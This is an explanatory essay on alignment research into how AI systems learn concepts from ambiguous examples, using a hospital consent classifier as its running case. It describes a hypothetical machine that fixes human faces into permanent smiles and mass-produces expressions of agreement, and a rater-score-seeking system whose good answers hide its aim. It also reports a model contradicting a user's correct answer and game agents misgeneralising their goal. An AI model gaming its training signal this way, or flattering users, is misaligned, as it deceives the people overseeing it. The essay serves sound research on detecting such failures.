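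The recommended order, learning concepts before values, works well for volume, which a child can learn without taking a view about fairness. Consent is harder to separate from values. Whether a tailored disclosure counts as pressure depends on how much weight someone gives to a patient's independence, so a system could not finish learning the concept before acquiring the values. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about smiles. He thinks people exclude a molecule-sized smiley face from the category because of what they want the category for, and someone classifying artworks would readily say that the painted Mona Lisa is smiling.

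### The smile-trained machine, revisited

Hibbard proposed basing a machine's values on its ability to recognise human happiness. In his essay on the proposal, Yudkowsky argued that Hibbard had underestimated how complicated a concept like "smile" is, because people apply it without noticing the values involved. He also accused Hibbard of assuming that a superintelligent machine would find an answer stupid just because people do.

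Sixteen years later, commenters on the essay argued that events had refuted it. Yudkowsky had ridiculed the idea of making a chess program by showing a neural network winning and losing games, and such networks now play chess. One critic asked a language model about the molecular smiley, reported that it gave the answer people would want, and concluded that Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive bias. This objection resembles Belrose and Pope's reply to counting arguments.

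Others defended Yudkowsky, arguing that a system trying to get high scores from human raters would also give the answer people want, so people can't tell from the answer what the system is trying to do. They added that Yudkowsky always expected a superintelligent machine to know what people mean, and that he saw the difficulty as making it care. The critic's supporters replied that current language models do not generally aim for high scores, and that the essay describes the real problem as one of communication, of "transmitting category boundaries".

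The critics seem right that the essay says labelled data cannot convey such a boundary, and the language model's answer is evidence that a machine can acquire one anyway. But that answer does not show that Hibbard's method would have worked. The language model succeeded mostly because it had already been trained on an enormous amount of human writing before anyone asked it about smiles, whereas Hibbard's machine was to learn from faces, voices and body language.

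The defenders are right that another part of the essay is unaffected. There, Yudkowsky supposes that the machine's concept covers exactly the human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it fixes people's faces in permanent smiles and copies them. It classifies every face correctly and still goes wrong, because recognising smiles is not the same as wanting people to be happy. In 2004 Hibbard amended his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would correct the machine's idea of happiness, and Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then mass-produce expressions of agreement.

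A system can therefore have a concept without acting on it. Haiku 4.5 added 5 and 8 correctly but still contradicted the user's right answer. The designer could see the same problem at the second hospital. When asked about the woman whose spoken agreement nobody wrote down, the system might explain clearly that she had consented, and then cancel her operation because her file contains no form.

If a system already has many human concepts, the labels have to determine which of them will control what it does, rather than build the concept of consent out of six features. A language model probably has the concepts of consent, of recorded agreement, and of whatever a labelling team would approve. All three fit the twelve cases, so the designer could not tell from a good answer to an exam question about consent which one the model would use to decide who gets an operation.

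## Can a system tell that its examples leave a concept open?

The designer may not be able to see which concept a system is using, but could try to build a system that reports when its examples fit more than one concept. Rules A and B give different verdicts on 32 of the 64 possible cases, and a reliable label for any of those 32 would eliminate one of the rules. A colleague could supply that label in a minute. A system that kept both rules and requested a label for the first patient on whom they differed would have exposed the problem soon after arriving at the second hospital.

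### Asking when the rules disagree

In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) use the term "inductive ambiguity identification" for the task of detecting when examples leave a concept open. They illustrate it with a story about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. The Soviet tanks were all photographed on sunny days and the American tanks on cloudy ones, so the network learned to detect brightness. (The story is probably apocryphal, and the weather differs between versions.) Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days, and request clarification.

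One method they discuss is KWIK learning, short for "knows what it knows". MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), a talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains it as a game. Someone picks a true rule h* from the hypothesis space. For each case x, h*(x) is the probability that a person would give x a positive label. Cases then arrive one at a time, and the learner has two options:

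- It can give an answer ŷ, and it loses the game if |ŷ − h*(x)| > ε.
- It can output ⊥, meaning "ambiguous", and see a person's label for the case.

The learner has to avoid losing and must not output ⊥ too often. It keeps every rule that has done well so far, answers when those rules agree to within ε, and otherwise outputs ⊥. Unlike the theorem used to calculate that the designer should collect 192 examples, this method does not require new cases to come from the same distribution as the old ones.

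The designer's twelve labels fit 17 conjunctions, namely rule A and 16 rules that require a record. If people always answer correctly, each question eliminates at least one of the 17, so the system asks at most 16 questions. It may need only one. If it asks about the woman whose spoken agreement nobody wrote down, the label "consent" eliminates all 16 rules that require a record. If it asks about the man who signed a form he could not follow, the label "no consent" eliminates rule B and seven others, and leaves nine.

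A system that chooses its own questions might pick the case that divides the remaining rules most evenly. That is usually sensible, but here it would take five questions and leave the unrecorded agreement until last. This is because 16 of the 17 rules give the same verdict on the unrecorded agreement, so if the system weights the rules equally, the expected information from asking about it is small.

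### Training classifiers to disagree

Training a neural network does not produce a list of the rules that fit its data. Developers can train several networks and compare them, but the networks tend to learn the same simple feature. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) mentions a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a thin drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and then does worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

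Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several outputs, called heads. Each head must predict the labels in the training data. The network also processes unlabelled cases from the setting where people will use it, and on those cases training pushes the heads' predictions towards statistical independence. For two heads, it reduces their mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

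where the sum runs over every pair of predictions a and b. This is zero when one head's prediction carries no information about the other's. Lee and colleagues do not simply reward disagreement, because a head could then reverse the other head's answers on every unlabelled case while relying on the same feature.

People then label the cases on which the heads disagree most, and the system keeps the head that gets the most of these right. If the training pictures show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may learn the animals and the other the backgrounds. A single picture of a cow in the desert shows which head learned the animals.

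Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on bird photographs, using a training set in which waterbirds always appeared against water and landbirds against land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that each method classified least accurately. DivDis scored 82.4 per cent, while a pair of ordinarily trained classifiers, with the same chance to select the better one, scored 36.0 per cent. On images of possible tumours from a hospital that had supplied none of the labelled data, DivDis scored 90.4 per cent and the best of five rival methods scored 86.7 per cent. DivDis did less well on celebrity photographs, scoring 55 per cent on the worst group.

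The designer would need unlabelled files from the second hospital before the system made any decisions there. The method also works best when the competing rules are unrelated in those files. Suppose half the patients there have validly consented, and the records are wrong in 30 per cent of cases whether or not the patient has. The verdicts of rules A and B then share about 0.12 bits of information, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If instead the only errors are that one valid agreement in a hundred goes unrecorded, they share about 0.96 bits. Training would then push the heads away from this pair and towards two less related rules, and the system might never ask about an unrecorded agreement.

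### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, who imagined the planet where diamonds are grue, has worked on a related idea called concept extrapolation. The 2022 AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* describes it as extending a system's concepts sensibly to different situations. A system that understands "mass" in everyday physics might have to apply the concept after learning about relativity, and one that recognises hot dogs might encounter a new combination of sausage and bread.

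In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the video game in which agents ran past the coin. Their agent first learned which situations earned a reward in levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without finding out what earned a reward. Their algorithm, ACE, produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person compared a picture illustrating each and chose the coin. After further training on the chosen function, the agent took the test below on 50,000 new levels.

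| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right | 55.5% |
| Ordinary training | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both goals without asking | 65.4% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.7% |

One answer made a clear difference, though the agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. ACE is proprietary, so it is hard for other researchers to check how it found the two candidates. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a simpler remedy. When researchers placed the coin at random in some training levels, agents were less likely to ignore it. But someone who does this must already suspect that the coin's position matters.

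In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman re-created the tank story with photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones. An ordinary classifier separated the training pictures perfectly by brightness. Their algorithm found a second explanation of the labels, and a person could tell which explanation was right by looking at only the two pictures on which they differed most. The three gave no technical details, and when a reader asked for some, they pointed to a forthcoming paper.

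All these tests are at least three years old, and their conditions were favourable. The researchers built most of the datasets around two explanations they already knew about, such as animal and background or coin and right-hand wall. A designer who knew both explanations could have added examples that tell them apart.

### The rules a system can compare

KWIK learning's guarantee holds only if one of the rules the system considers is correct. Taylor and colleagues call this a strong assumption and say that efficient KWIK methods exist only for simple hypothesis spaces. The table shows how the hospital system's questions depend on which rules it considers, assuming the designer means rule A.

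| Rules the system considers | Number that fit the twelve labels | Questions needed to settle the other 52 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with a single condition | 1 (rule B) | 0 |
| All conjunctions | 17 | 1 to 16 |
| Every possible concept | 2^52 | 52 |

The system in the first row has no alternative to compare with rule B, so it classifies the woman's unrecorded agreement as "no consent" without asking, even though it follows the KWIK method perfectly. The system in the last row has to ask about every kind of case it has not seen, so the staff might as well make the decisions themselves. The inductive bias that lets a system generalise also determines what it is uncertain about.

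Strong preferences have nearly the same effect as a restricted hypothesis space. Under the four-bit code described earlier, rule A has only about 0.02 per cent of the probability after the twelve labels. A system that uses this prior and asks only when it is less than 99 per cent confident will not ask about the woman.

MIRI has studied a weaker requirement, that the system's prior Q should contain a "grain of truth". If P is the unknown correct prior, every rule f must satisfy

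Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

for some fixed number k. Early results suggested that a system could then do fairly well and avoid catastrophes in at least some settings. If the correct prior gave rule A an even chance, the four-bit code would need a k of about 2,600. The larger k has to be, the less the assumption promises about the system's prior.

A system can also lack the features it needs to state the intended rule. None of the designer's six features records who wrote a patient's disclosure or why. If the person who fills in the file does not consider a tailored text to be pressure, the file looks exactly like case 1, and every rule that fits the labels classifies it as consent. The system therefore does not ask about this patient, even though the five labellers are split.

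### Asking about the wrong thing

Even when rules disagree, the difference may not matter to anyone. *Different way classifiers can be diverse* considers pictures of lions and huskies, which a classifier could separate by colour, terrain, background plants or the animals themselves. DivDis with two heads might learn terrain and colour. Because it keeps whichever head scores higher on the new labels, it would then choose the better of two wrong rules. If that head still scored low, the designer could at least tell that something was missing.

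Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* distinguishes finding the exact boundary of one concept from noticing that the examples fit several concepts. In the tank story, a system that has settled on brightness might show its user meaningless patterns of intermediate brightness. The user says they show no tank, and the system concludes that only very bright pictures show tanks. The hospital's system could similarly ask about forms with a smudged signature or a missing date. Correct answers would teach it a more precise version of rule B.

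The order of questions also matters, because people have limited patience. In an early description of the problem, a hypothetical system spends its first week asking its programmers about wind patterns and its second asking about elevation. They have lost interest by the time it asks whether the people in its examples need to have brains.

A language model can ask questions in words and suggest features that nobody listed. A model asked to interpret the twelve cases could propose "the patient agreed" and "there is paperwork", and ask which the designer meant. But Lee, Koh and colleagues, in *Generating Diverse Hypotheses for Inductive Reasoning*, found that when a language model samples many candidate rules, it often produces the same rule in different words. More random sampling helped only up to a point, because the text deteriorated. They instead have the model list distinct concepts first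 and then build a rule from each. Without a step like this, ten proposals that agree about the woman may be rewordings of a single rule.

Developers can also train a model to request clarification. *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity* (2024) describes a method for questions of general knowledge. It counts as failures both answering an ambiguous question without resolving the ambiguity and requesting clarification of a clear one. The method is meant to increase requests for clarification where they are needed without losing correct answers elsewhere. Training relies on the ambiguity that the model itself detects, so a model that detects only one reading of a question gets no signal that it should have requested clarification.

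A commenter on Arbital's article thought a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about two competing classifications, so the difficulty lay more in motivation than in inference. This may well be true of a language model that can already explain why the woman consented. Another commenter replied that a system cannot rely on knowing what its user wants while it is still learning by induction what a "user" or "wanting" is.

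### Wrong answers, missing answers and no answer in time

A system that discards a rule after one contrary label can lose the correct rule to a single labelling error. Suppose a labeller errs once in ten cases and the system asks the five questions described above. A wrong answer to any of them would eliminate rule A, the rule the designer meant, so the system has a 41 per cent chance of rejecting it. If three people answered each question independently and the majority decided, the risk would fall to about 13 per cent, but the system would need fifteen answers instead of five. KWIK learning allows for noise by having each rule predict the probability of a label, but learning a probability also takes repeated answers.

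More answers do not settle the case of the tailored disclosure, on which the five labellers voted three to two. A system that asks only one labeller will treat that answer as settled. If it asks all five, it can report the split and leave the decision to the hospital.

When nobody is available to answer, a system can use what MIRI calls "conservative concepts", which exclude anything unusual. A system with a conservative concept of a sandwich might reject some good sandwiches, but it would not serve a toxic one. At the hospital, the corresponding policy is to count a case as consent only if all 17 conjunctions count it, that is, only if the agreement satisfies rule A and is on record. This protects the man who could not follow his form, but it also cancels the woman's operation. The cancellation could seriously harm her, so the designer cannot assume that abstaining is safe.

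### Feedback about feedback

The methods described so far all use a fixed procedure to turn people's answers into a choice of rule. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, wants systems that can also learn how to interpret the answers. He calls this learning normativity and models it on how children learn a language. Children learn to tell correct usage from errors even though the speech they hear contains mistakes, nobody can state all the rules, and people are sometimes wrong about what is correct.

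*Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* applies this to AI. If people cannot perfectly specify what they value, a system can try to learn it from their feedback. But the designer must then specify how the system should learn from feedback, and may get that wrong too. Demski proposes that the system should be able to learn at every level, with no level final.

At the hospital, a nurse's label for a patient is feedback at the lowest level. A colleague might add that labels from the end of a long shift are less reliable, which changes how the system should interpret the nurse's labels. Someone else might then object that the system has begun to ignore every label it did not expect, which is feedback on how it judges reliability. Later evidence could lead the system to reinterpret any of this feedback, including the objection.

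Demski also wants people to be able to criticise the way a system reaches its answers. This would help the designer, since rule B's verdicts at the first hospital are all correct but reached for the wrong reason. A DivDis experiment shows a simple version of this. Each training image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. A tool that highlights the parts of an image a head relies on showed that one head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the labels were about vehicles could choose between the heads by looking at the highlights on a single training image.

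Rejecting one bad rule at a time achieves little, however. Under the four-bit code, if the designer tells the system that rule B is wrong, its probability passes to the other rules in proportion to what they already had. Rules that require a record and one other condition then hold about 91 per cent of the probability, while rule A rises only from 0.02 per cent to 0.09 per cent. The designer meant that paperwork is the wrong kind of reason, but the system would have to generalise from the rejection of rule B to learn this. A separate component could learn which kinds of rule people reject, but Demski points out that nobody would then be correcting that component. He wants people's criticism to apply to the whole process, and has described only partial attempts at a mathematical theory of this. He acknowledged that his first attempt fixes how the system turns feedback into changes in its beliefs,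 so the system cannot reinterpret feedback as he had hoped.

Demski accepts that people can give explicit feedback at only a limited number of levels, so lessons from one level have to carry over to others. He suggests that a preference for simple explanations is a good starting point at nearly every level but will need additional information. It would need that information in the hospital example, where simplicity favoured rule B.

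Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubts that people can give good feedback at high levels of abstraction, because they often overlook considerations that would be obvious in a particular case. For example, people might well approve the principle "Give less weight to labels that most other labellers reject" as a way to handle errors, without thinking of cases where it fails. A system that followed it would discount the one rater who knows African American English and recognises that a remark the others have marked as offensive is friendly. Most people would see the mistake if someone showed them the remark.

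Shah thinks a less ambitious target may be enough. The system would need to interpret feedback well enough to produce good outcomes and have a reasonable notion of what it means to be helpful. He also thinks it is important for people to give feedback while the system is working, because it is too hard to provide all of it well at the start.
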